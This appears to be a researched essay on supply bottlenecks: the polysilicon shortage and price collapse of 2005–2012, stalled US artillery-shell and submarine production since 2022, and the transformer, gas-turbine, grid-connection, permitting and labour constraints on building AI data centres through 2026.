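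Buyers felt the shortage mainly through prices. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reported that the shortage had abruptly halted a roughly 40-year decline in panel prices. In 2006 panels sold for about €3.40 a watt, although Peter Fath, a consultant, thought manufacturers could make a reasonable profit at €2.40 to €2.50. At contract prices, more expensive silicon added perhaps 30 or 40 cents a watt compared with 2003, which explains only part of the high price. Firms throughout the supply chain could also charge more because subsidised demand was strong.

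Customers would also pay only so much for panels. Panel prices in Europe began to fall in mid-2006, while silicon was still getting more expensive. Wieland Koornstra, who ran the Dutch company Girasolar, put the shortfall in finished panels at only 10% and blamed cell and wafer makers, especially in China, for overpaying to keep their new factories busy.

### Stretching the supply

Thinner wafers eased the shortage fastest. The usual thickness fell from 330 micrometres in 2004 to 270 in 2005 and 210–240 in 2006. Bernreuter Research estimates that the silicon needed per watt dropped from 13 grams to 10 in 2005 alone, enough to make 30% more cells from the same tonnage. Progress then slowed. In 2006 Sun & Wind Energy expected 8.5 grams by 2008, but Jäger-Waldau still put it at 10 in September 2008. By 2023 a new gigawatt of panels needed a quarter of the polysilicon it had needed in 2006.

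Manufacturers could also avoid polysilicon altogether by making thin-film panels, which carry a very thin layer of semiconductor on glass or another base. Thin-film panels' share of shipments in the United States rose from 12% in 2004 to 30% in 2006, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Photovoltaic Cell and Module Shipments by Type, 2004-2006*. World output of thin-film panels more than doubled in 2007, to about 400 megawatts.

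Total solar output rose by about 1,500 megawatts in 2007, and thin film probably contributed only a little over 200. Most of the growth must have come from larger silicon supplies, including 60% more scrap from the chip industry, and from using less silicon per watt, although Bernreuter Research treats thin film as the main reason for the market's fast growth that year. Van Sark and colleagues had expected thin film to take about 25% of the market by 2010. After the shortage its share was 12–14%, according to CORDIS's *Annual photovoltaics production on the rise, JRC reports*. Cheaper silicon had probably removed much of its advantage.

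### Prepaid contracts and new plants

Solar firms began accepting long-term contracts in spring 2005, when the spot price had reached $80. They typically paid 10–20% of the contract's total value in advance, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon shortages will spur thin film CAGR of 70 percent through 2010*. The contracts added no silicon immediately, but they helped finance new plants and moved some of the risk of a glut from the supplier to the buyer. The American cell maker SunPower, for example, made advance payments to DC Chemical, a South Korean chemical company that had never made polysilicon before. DC Chemical, later renamed OCI, became one of the world's largest producers.

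Some of the contracts set prices on the expectation that silicon would soon be much cheaper. Solar in China (2007), a blog, reproduced an announcement by the Chinese panel maker Suntech of a contract with Asia Silicon, with deliveries from the second half of 2008. Suntech had to pay for the silicon whether or not it took delivery, but the price was set in advance to fall each year, eventually to well below $40 a kilogram. The spot price was over $300 when the contract was announced.

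The established producers expanded too. Hemlock, the American market leader, planned to raise its capacity from 7,700 tonnes at the end of 2005 to 19,500 four years later, and Wacker planned to go from 5,500 to 14,500. In 2006 two Chinese companies were making small amounts of polysilicon, but the head of a Swiss wafer company said it could not use the material. Even so, dozens of firms entered the business, especially in China, and the number of plants worldwide rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010. The new plants were still difficult to start up. PV Tech's *Polysilicon supply chain issues emerging as spot prices rise, says Barclays Capital* describes fires and other technical problems that halted production at the new plant of LDK, a Chinese wafer maker.

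### The price collapse

The new capacity began to arrive in 2008, just as demand weakened. Spain had offered generous payments for solar plants finished by late September. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2009) shows that the country installed 2.7 gigawatts that year, almost half the total for the countries surveyed. The Spanish government then limited new subsidised plants to 500 megawatts a year, and the financial crisis made large projects elsewhere harder to fund. By December the spot price was $165, and in the second half of 2009 it settled at $55–60.

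Many people in the industry did not foresee how far prices would fall. Sun & Wind Energy (2010) reports that Michael Rogol of Photon Consulting had predicted a year earlier that the price would be about $275, roughly five times the actual price.

The first companies to fail were makers of upgraded metallurgical silicon, a less pure substitute that had attracted investors during the shortage. In 2009, three customers ended their contracts with the Canadian producer Bécancour Silicon. The company sold two tonnes in the last quarter of that year and stopped production.

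Rising demand helped the polysilicon makers recover for a while. Solar installations grew by 158% in 2010, and the spot price was back at $79 in March 2011. But the largest producers were about to open more plants, and panel makers, who had overestimated demand, had built up about 10 gigawatts of unsold stock. The price fell below $30 by the end of 2011 and to about $16 a year later.

More than 40 polysilicon plants, most of them Chinese, closed between late 2010 and early 2013. Companies leaving the business sold their inventory for whatever they could get, which pushed the price down further. The surviving producers ran below capacity, with Wacker at 66% in the last quarter of 2012 and OCI down to 40% by the end of the year. Long-term contracts only partly protected them, because they had to renegotiate once the spot price was far below the contract price. Among the buyers, the Norwegian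 company REC closed its wafer plants in 2012, and SolarWorld, the parent of Deutsche Solar, later went bankrupt.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

The average spot price of polysilicon was $250 in 2006. If a company decided to build a plant that year and construction took three years, the plant opened in 2009, when the average was $80. During those three years, the high price kept attracting other investors because the plants under construction had not yet added to supply. Once the price fell, owners of half-built plants could not stop without losing much of what they had spent, so capacity continued to grow.

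Companies also planned as if their rivals would not expand. By July 2008, cell makers had announced plans totaling more than 35 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2010, while forecasts for the 2010 market ranged from 6 to 17 gigawatts. Some of the plans were never serious, and companies abandoned others when conditions changed. Trina Solar, a Chinese panel maker, dropped its plan for a 10,000-tonne polysilicon plant in April 2008, after suppliers began to offer it better contracts.

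A glut can last for years because a finished plant is worth running as long as the price covers its running costs, even if the owner will never recover the cost of building it. The price therefore tends to fall towards the highest running costs among the plants still needed to meet demand. It recovers when enough plants close or demand catches up.

Suppliers who have lived through a bust are slow to expand in the next boom. Polysilicon makers hesitated in 2004 because of what had happened in 1998, as American toolmakers had in 1940 and memory-chip makers have in the AI boom. Their caution is reasonable, since the supplier bears most of the loss if the boom ends early, while its customers benefit from any spare capacity. But it prolongs the next shortage and raises the price, which draws in more newcomers. Between 1981 and 2004, the contract price of polysilicon took seven or eight years to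 go from peak to trough or back. The solar boom shortened the next rise to four years.

This pattern depends on who pays for the losses. After the crash of 2011–12, Chinese producers with subsidies and cheap electricity kept building plants in an oversupplied market, partly to drive out competitors with higher costs. Apart from brief interruptions, the oversupply lasted until 2020. Demand then recovered just after more than a dozen producers had closed, and the price rose to a peak of $39 in 2022. By the end of 2024, Chinese capacity had reached about 3.25 million tonnes, and in December 2025 the price was below $7. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025) warned that closing too many plants could cause another shortage by 2028.

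## Explosives, presses and shipyard workers in American arms production since 2022

The polysilicon shortage ended after high prices drew dozens of new firms into the business. Weapons have one dominant buyer and few makers, so the government usually has to pay for extra capacity itself. With strong support in Congress, the United States has spent billions of dollars trying to make more artillery shells and attack submarines. Both programmes missed their targets, but shell output rose to about two and a half times its early 2022 level, while submarine output hardly changed.

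### Shell output since 2022

The United States has given Ukraine more than three million 155-millimetre shells, the standard size for American and allied howitzers. According to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), donations, training, tests and foreign sales have reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million shells. Even if no more were fired or sold, replacing those shells would take over eight years at the March 2026 rate of production, or three years at the official target of 100,000 a month.

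| Date | Output per month | Next official target |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000–14,500 | – |
| 2023 | 28,000 | 70,000–80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026, since put back |

The 2023 figures come from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, though the Army was much further from that rate than the title suggests. The 2024 and July 2025 figures come from *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025). Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reports that as late as June 2025, the Army's armaments chief expected to miss the October deadline by only a few months.

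Monthly output of 155 mm shells nearly tripled in two and a half years and then stalled. The drop from 40,000 to 36,000 may not be real, because officials sometimes quote output and sometimes capacity. The U.S. Army's *Army seeks to expand and accelerate 155 mm production*, for example, gives a monthly capacity of over 42,000, more than three times the 2022 output.

### From forged steel to a finished round

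One plant forges and machines steel into a hollow shell body, which the Army calls a projectile metal part. Another plant fills the body with explosive and packs it for shipment. A gun crew also needs a fuse and a propellant charge to fire the shell. As in 1915, none of these parts can replace another.

Officials were vague at first about which part was scarce. In July 2025 the Army spokesman Steve Warren attributed the latest delay to "Supply chains, raw materials, et cetera", according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. A year later, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) called metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo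 production* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each plant.

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Actual in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
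| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished rounds. Some of the extra bodies may have been waiting for explosive or meant for other customers. But the gap suggests that filling and assembly, not metal parts, limited output in March 2026. Army officials also told the inspectors that loading capacity was below its goal. The two findings are compatible, since metal parts would become the limit once loading capacity grew.

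Loading capacity should grow soon. The Army is modernising its Iowa plant, where it ordered a new $635 million artillery complex in August 2025 (Chambers, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*, 2025). It has also opened loading plants in Arkansas and Kansas. The Kansas plant will be able to finish 12,000 shells a month at full capacity (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*). In total, the Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027.

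The Army will be able to load more shells than it has shell bodies to fill. Its latest plan is to get 20,000 bodies a month from the Mesquite plant and another 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028, which would bring the total to 100,000 if the other three plants also reach their goals. Before then, the Army could be able to load 140,000 shells a month but would have at most about 91,000 bodies, or 71,000 if Mesquite still produced none. Altman writes that the Army expects to pass 100,000 rounds a month by the end of 2027, but that forecast covers only loading.

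TNT is another possible weak point. The United States stopped making it in the 1980s and has relied on imports since. In a May 2026 notice, copied by the procurement website Govly, the Army required firms that wanted to load shells to supply their own bulk TNT. This leaves contractors to deal with any shortage, but it doesn't prove that loading lines ever stood idle for lack of TNT.

Propellant charges travel in metal containers, and Major General John Reim said that designing new ones had been "a serious limiting factor" in delivering at scale, according to the U.S. Army. The manufacturer Conco has since opened a container factory in Indiana.

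### The presses at Mesquite

The shell bodies from Mesquite are missing because the Army took a risk to save time. In November 2022 it gave the contract to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems (GD-OTS), which already ran the Scranton plant. The company proposed to buy machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it to make the M795, which is longer and slightly heavier. Nobody had proved the process, but the machinery was available, and Army officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new equipment. They considered the plan a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity".

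GD-OTS missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and in August 2025 the Army ordered a work halt that lasted until the end of April 2026. By March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million and had not received one acceptable part. Purpose-built equipment would have arrived by the end of 2025 even if it had taken three years. As with American machine tools in the 1940s, having the right type of machine mattered more than having one quickly.

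Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, told Congress in February 2026 that he was not happy with the plant either, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Army has since decided not to invest any more in it. Altman cites a Bloomberg News report that General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment supplied by the Turkish company Repkon. The plant will have two production lines instead of three and will mainly serve foreign buyers.

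Scranton fell 20,000 a month short because of problems upgrading its equipment. Officials there told the inspectors that GD-OTS had been slow to respond and had maintained equipment poorly. They also objected that the Army had not invited other firms to compete for Mesquite. The Army's contracting command replied that nobody had raised this concern with it at the time and that the proper authorities had approved the decision.

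### Two submarines ordered, about one built

The Navy ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines a year from 2011 to 2024, but the shipyards have never built them that fast. Most of the figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). The June 2025 figure is from *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

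| Date | Production rate, boats per year | Navy's target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | up to 1.9 | 2.0 |
| October 2023 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.4 by the end of 2023 |
| End of 2024 | 1.13 | 1.5 by the end of 2024 |
| June 2025 | 1.0 | 2.0 by 2028 |

By October 2025 the Navy had ordered 41 Virginia-class boats and had 26 in service. At the recent rate, the other 15 would take about 13 years to deliver. In July 2026 it ordered nine more and five larger Columbia-class missile submarines for $76.6 billion (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). By September its delivery goals were for 2031–2032 (Willett, 2026, *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*), so the 2028 target has probably slipped. After that the Navy wants 2.33 boats a year, partly to replace the three to five it plans to sell to Australia.

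The number of attack submarines built understates how much work the yards are doing. If an early Virginia-class boat counts as one unit of work, a newer one with an extra missile section takes about 1.25 units and a Columbia-class boat about 2.5. The plan for two Virginias and one Columbia a year is therefore five units, compared with one unit a year before 2011. The fall from 1.9 attack submarines a year to 1.13 could reflect work shifting to the Columbia class. If the yards were completing the equivalent of a fifth to a third of a Columbia each year by 2024, their total output was no lower than before the pandemic.

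*U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that submarine construction hours rose from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. If the next two Virginia-class boats arrive on time, the Navy will have received four within 14 months. The first two were over three years late, so the Navy is receiving several overdue boats close together, and these deliveries don't mean that the yards are now building more than two boats a year.

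The hours give a rough measure of how much more work the yards need to do. In 2022 a Navy official said five million hours was half the work on a Virginia-class boat. At ten million hours a boat, the full plan would need 40 to 50 million hours a year, depending on whether the official meant a new boat or an early one. If the two counts cover the same work, the yards would have to increase their hours by another 40–70%.

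### More workers, but no more boats

The shipyards increased their hiring by 41% in 2023 and exceeded their hiring targets in 2024. Yet the production rate was lower at the end of 2024 than in October 2023. Rear Admiral Jonathan Rucker, who led the attack submarine programme, said in November 2024 that attrition, proficiency and efficiency all had to improve. He also mentioned work that the yards and their suppliers had not done correctly the first time. The GAO had earlier attributed rising costs on the Virginia class partly to less experienced workers, in a report quoted by the South China Morning Post.

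Experienced shipyard workers are retiring, and many new ones leave. Navy officials told the GAO that low pay leads newer workers to leave for less strenuous jobs at similar wages. Training programmes for skilled trades also produce too few workers, partly because of high attrition, according to NTSA's *Maritime Workforce Education Isn’t Working, Report Finds*. Data-centre builders also need some of the same trades as the yards, such as electricians.

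In April 2025 the Navy changed a contract to pay for higher wages, and one of the submarine builders soon reported better recruitment and retention. But a Coast Guard shipbuilder lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby yard that had raised wages with Navy help. Higher pay can keep people in shipbuilding who would otherwise have left for other industries, but it doesn't add to the total workforce when it only moves workers from one yard to another, as poaching did in 1915.

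Late parts, as well as a shortage of labour, limited submarine construction. About 70% of the critical suppliers for submarine construction are the sole source of what they make. When one of them is late, a yard has to build sections out of order, which is less efficient. In October 2024 the head of General Dynamics said that its submarine yard, Electric Boat, would scale back work because major components were late. More workers would have achieved little there until the parts arrived. But the Congressional Research Service notes that suppliers are short of workers too, so a lack of skilled people may have caused some of the delays.

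The government has invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since 2018, paying for shipyard buildings, training, outsourcing and grants to suppliers. The results are hard to judge. Oakley and her colleagues asked for the files on 15 of the most expensive projects and found monthly progress updates in only three. Only a few files recorded the starting point, the expected result and progress towards it. Navy officials said they would need significantly more money but could not say how much.

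### Why shell output rose further

A shell plant makes thousands of identical shells a week, so the work suits automation today, as it suited the dilution of skilled labor in 1915. Submarine welders and pipefitters repeat the same task far less often, and a mistake can delay everyone who works on that section afterwards.

Shipbuilders can still move some of the work out of their yards. Other companies now build structural sections of submarines and ship them to the yards for assembly. In 2022 the Navy expected this outsourced work to grow from two million hours a year to five million by 2025, which would still have been less than a quarter of that year's total hours. Only two American yards, Electric Boat and Newport News, can build nuclear-powered ships, so they have to do the final assembly.

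The time a new shipyard worker takes to become proficient is harder to estimate. The hiring surge of 2023–24 had not raised the production rate by June 2025, and construction hours rose sharply only in 2026. That timing is consistent with a delay of two or three years, but late parts could have produced the same pattern, and higher wages may explain some of the 2026 increase.

The time it takes to build a submarine is a weaker explanation. Money spent in 2023 could not have produced a finished boat by 2025, but the production rate reflects the pace of work on unfinished boats, which is why it could be 1.0 in a year when the Navy received two. The rate should therefore have responded to the spending before any new boat was complete.

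The Army could also get shell bodies from more than one plant. When Mesquite failed, three other plants kept working, and the Army began looking for more suppliers. A submarine yard has no alternative when only one company makes a part. But GD-OTS runs three of the four shell plants, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

The shell programme has hit a bottleneck despite having more suppliers and simpler work. All of its growth came before the autumn of 2024, and since then the Army has been waiting for a few large pieces of equipment to work. Replacing that equipment can solve the problem if the replacements meet the specifications. A shipyard that loses experienced workers, however, has to train new ones and then keep them.

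### Unsteady orders

Industry representatives and outside analysts also blame the government as a customer. *Outlining the Challenges to U.S. Naval Shipbuilding* (Daniels, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that inconsistent budgets, plans and contracts make it hard for shipbuilders to invest for the long term. Matthew Paxton of the Shipbuilders Council of America, a trade association, told the North State Journal that the yards lose workers when plans change and that the Navy is then surprised that they are gone.

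The Navy bought few submarines in the 1990s, and the industry shrank. A lack of orders explains that decline better than it explains what has happened since. The Navy later ordered two Virginia-class submarines a year for 14 years, and the yards accumulated a backlog they could not clear. Even with a full order book, a supplier may hesitate to build a factory that takes decades to pay off, especially since the Navy ordered only one Virginia in 2025.

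Shell makers have more reason to worry about future orders. In November 2026 the GAO found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the military needs, according to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026), so a company deciding whether to pay for a new forging press can't be sure how many shells the Army will buy once it has rebuilt its stocks.

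## Transformers, turbines and grid connections for data centres, 2021–2026

Unlike American shell makers, the companies that build transformers and gas turbines have years of orders ahead and customers who pay deposits, but they still can't keep up with demand. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts usually needs large power transformers, a grid connection and a power plant to supply it. Any of these can now take longer than building the data centre, which a fast developer finishes in under a year.

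Many developers have responded by installing their own engines and turbines, so it is disputed whether power limits how much AI compute the United States can add or only determines where and when sites open.

### Why large power transformers are slow to make

In a transformer, alternating current flows through a coil wound around a steel core. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a second coil, and the number of turns in each coil determines how much the voltage rises or falls.

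Factories build large transformers almost one at a time. Utilities specify different voltages, sizes and safety margins, so engineers design each order separately, and a unit made for one substation may not suit another. Workers stack the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce energy losses. Only Cleveland-Cliffs makes this steel in the United States. Workers wind the copper coils and wrap them in paper insulation mostly by hand, and need long training to do it well. The assembly then dries for days in a vacuum oven, because moisture would weaken the insulation. If a unit fails the final high-voltage tests, workers may have to take it apart.

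The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveys lead times for this equipment in the United States.

| Period | Average wait for a power transformer |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks |
| 2024 | 120 weeks |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks |

The first two figures are from Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and the other two from its *Making the connection* (2025). Generator step-up units, which raise the voltage at power plants, took longer. For the second quarter of 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives 143 weeks and POWER Magazine gives 144.

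These averages are now more than a year old. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at the consultancy PwC who put lead times for high-capacity units at up to four years. But that is a maximum, and it had hardly changed since the previous summer, when *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) also reported waits of up to four years.

Factories could deliver a transformer in about 50 weeks in 2021, so building one should not take much longer than that. The other 78 weeks or so, which make up most of the wait, came from earlier orders or late materials.

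Data centres are only one cause of the transformer queue. Between 2019 and 2025, demand for generator step-up units rose by 274% and demand for substation transformers by 116%. New power plants need step-up units regardless of who uses their electricity, and utilities were also modernising old parts of the grid.

Prices also suggest a real shortage. Power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, according to POWER Magazine, and more expensive steel and copper explain only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had increased fourfold. For example, if a supplier's margin rose from 5% to 20% of the price, that would account for about 30 of the 77 percentage points.

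The size of the shortage is less certain. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-week drop in lead times that spring. If factories could fill only 70% of new orders, each quarter would add five or six weeks of work to the queue. Lead times may have dropped because some buyers cancelled or postponed their orders, since Wood Mackenzie links the long waits to delayed and abandoned projects. The drop may also reflect variation in average quotes between surveys.

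Utilities made the shortage of small transformers worse by stockpiling pole-top units in 2022 and 2023, and lead times fell once they had enough. Large transformers are harder to stockpile because each one is designed for a particular site.

American buyers have relied on foreign factories for large high-voltage transformers, and Behr expected those factories to supply 80% of the transformers they bought in 2025. Tariffs have raised the price of these imports. They have also raised costs for American factories, which Wood Mackenzie expected to pay more for materials such as copper.

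Transformer manufacturers are expanding. Siemens Energy is investing €220 million in its transformer factory in Nuremberg and is also investing in its American plants. Hitachi Energy is building a large transformer factory in Virginia and plans to open it in 2028. GE Vernova, the former power business of General Electric, bought full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE in early 2026 for about $5.3 billion. The purchase lets GE Vernova use its existing factories more fully, although it adds no new ones. In the first half of 2026, the company took $800 million of American transformer orders that its plants in other countries will fill.

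### Gas turbines sold out to 2030

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin rows of blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same gas. The first rows of blades work in gas hotter than their melting point. Few foundries can cast these blades, and jet engine makers need similar parts.

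Only three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, according to Dylan Patel. GE Vernova publishes its order book in gigawatts. A reservation holds a place in the production schedule until the customer signs a firm order.

| Date | Firm orders (GW) | Reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
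| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

On its July 2026 results call, GE Vernova (2026) said it expected to have at least 125 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract by the end of the year. That would leave it "mostly sold out" through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production also sold. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for 2031 deliveries. A customer who ordered in July 2026 would therefore probably have to wait until 2031, although a few earlier delivery slots may have remained.

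The company's production plans support this date. It had reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts and planned to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily, the company will make about 102 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, leaving about 23 of the 125 gigawatts for 2031 or later.

The wait for turbines has probably not shortened since July. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reports that the company's third-quarter orders were 96% higher than a year earlier. Its total backlog reached $197 billion, close to the $200 billion it had expected to reach in 2027. But the backlog includes grid equipment and servicing, so it does not show how much the turbine queue grew.

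Siemens Energy's queue was shorter. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reported in June that the company was fully booked until its 2028 financial year and that places for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The company's head of investor relations said that customers would pay a premium for faster delivery, especially for data centres, and that speed currently mattered more than efficiency.

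GE Vernova's turbine orders also cost over 20% more per kilowatt in the first half of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the increase came from a change in the product mix, including more small turbines and more equipment for combined-cycle plants.

The manufacturers have an interest in telling investors that they are sold out, as Japan Steel Works did in 2008. More than half of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts were reservations rather than firm orders, and some utilities that had reserved nuclear forgings never built their reactors. But GE Vernova expected to turn many of its reservations into firm orders in the second half of 2026, and Siemens Energy says its reservations take six to twelve months on average to become orders.

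According to Patel, some people who foresaw the power shortage in 2023–25 bought turbine capacity to resell and could later charge much more for it. Google's capital spending for 2026 includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

GE Vernova plans a cautious expansion, from 20 to 30 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030, or growth of about 11% a year. It will add machinery inside existing factories and pay for it with customers' deposits, much as solar firms helped to finance polysilicon plants. Turbine makers also remember the early 2000s, when an American boom in gas plants ended and left them with too much capacity. But high demand is attracting other suppliers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has come back to the American market.

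Data centres account directly for only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracted turbine capacity. The rest is for traditional customers such as utilities, but some of these need new plants because data centres are connecting to their grids, so the 20% figure understates data centres' share of demand. Since most of the turbines are for other customers, data-centre developers could get more by outbidding them, even if total production did not rise.

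### How a power plant or data centre gets connected

A new power plant can't simply connect to the nearest line, because its output could overload equipment far away. In most of the United States, the developer goes through these steps:

1. It applies to the grid operator, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the site.
2. The operator studies a group of applications together. Its engineers model the effect on the grid and estimate what upgrades the group will need.
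3. Each developer agrees to pay its share of the upgrades or withdraws. Withdrawals change the costs for everyone else, so the engineers may have to repeat the study.
4. A final study settles the equipment and costs, and the developer signs an interconnection agreement.
5. The owner of the power lines builds the upgrades, and the plant is tested and starts to deliver electricity.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which collects data on these queues, found that a typical plant completed in 2023 had applied to connect almost five years earlier, compared with less than two years for plants completed in 2008. Only 14% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. At the end of 2024 the queues held about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage, well above the capacity of all existing American power plants.

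A data centre goes through a different grid connection process from a power plant because it uses power instead of supplying it. The developer applies to the local utility and says how much power it wants and when. The utility's engineers check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load, and planners check whether there will be enough generation at peak times. The two sides then agree who pays for new equipment and often set a minimum bill, so that other customers don't cover the cost if the data centre never opens. The utility orders transformers and builds the substation, and may supply the site in stages.

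No single national record shows how long a grid connection takes. By late 2025, large users had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 200 gigawatts of demand, although the most its grid had ever served was about 85 gigawatts. Developers can't be planning to build all of that. Many apply in several places and keep the site that gets power first, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

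Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, partly to discourage such duplicate requests. Users of 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. New users of this size must also be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency.

In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, told grid operators to study proposed power plants in groups and give preference to projects that were ready to build. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the commission to consider federal rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts, whose connections states and utilities had mostly handled. In December the commission ordered PJM, the largest American grid operator, to write clearer rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant.

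These changes can shorten the studies and remove speculative projects, but they can't speed up the last step if the utility is waiting two and a half years for a transformer.

### Permits and local opposition

A developer with enough equipment may still lack permission to build. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

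Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion was blocked. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt of AI compute, that would be a little more than one gigawatt if the announced values included chips. They often don't, so the capacity involved could be several times larger.

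Some developers whose plans are rejected in one place build nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large proposed data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer then planned to build it outside the city with a cooling system that needed less water.

Developers who generate their own power also need air pollution permits. Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble with these in Memphis, Tennessee, and later built a power plant across the state border. Patel thinks Musk would choose Texas if he could start again, because its rules are easier. Patel also argues that the country is large, data centres take up little land and some remote places will always accept them.

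That argument is convincing for the national total as long as only a minority of places refuse. But if many of the areas with spare grid capacity, gas pipelines and workers turn data centres away, the remaining sites will cost more and take longer to prepare.

### Electricians

About 5,000 people worked at peak on the 1.2-gigawatt data centre that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Patel's interviewer scaled this up to about 400,000 workers for 100 gigawatts. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians.

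If every site needed its peak workforce at the same time and for a full year, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the country to add in 2026 would have taken about 83,000 people, including many who were not electricians. That is a manageable share of a construction workforce of several million, but the pool of electricians trained for high-voltage work is much smaller.

Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. But he also expects developers to need fewer workers per gigawatt because factories, mostly in Asia, will do more of the assembly. A factory might ship a two-megawatt power unit with its parts already connected, or a whole row of servers with its cooling and cables in place, leaving far fewer connections to make on site. This resembles dilution in 1915 because it moves skilled work away from where skilled workers are scarce.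 However, developers who adopt the new designs first may face new delays.

Some evidence suggests that labour shortages have already delayed projects. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had postponed the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied delays at any of the sites it needed to meet its commitments.

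### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating power "behind the meter", meaning on their own side of the grid connection or with no connection at all. Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to work this way.

A gigawatt of compute needs much more than a gigawatt of generators. Patel measures compute only by the power that the servers draw, then adds 20–30% for cooling and electrical losses. He notes that turbines run at about 90% of their rated output, and that PJM aims for roughly 20% more capacity than it needs. If a developer made all three allowances, each gigawatt of compute would require 1.6 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators, or 32–35 gigawatts for the 20 gigawatts of compute he forecasts for 2026.

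The developer can choose from several kinds of equipment:

- **Aeroderivative turbines** are based on aircraft engines. They are smaller than the turbines in combined-cycle plants and use more gas for each unit of electricity. Boom Supersonic, a company that designs airliners, is developing one with Crusoe.
- **Reciprocating engines** have pistons, like a car or ship engine. About ten companies make medium-speed ones, and engine makers with falling vehicle sales could convert some of their factories. The cloud company Nebius is running ship engines at a New Jersey data centre for Microsoft.
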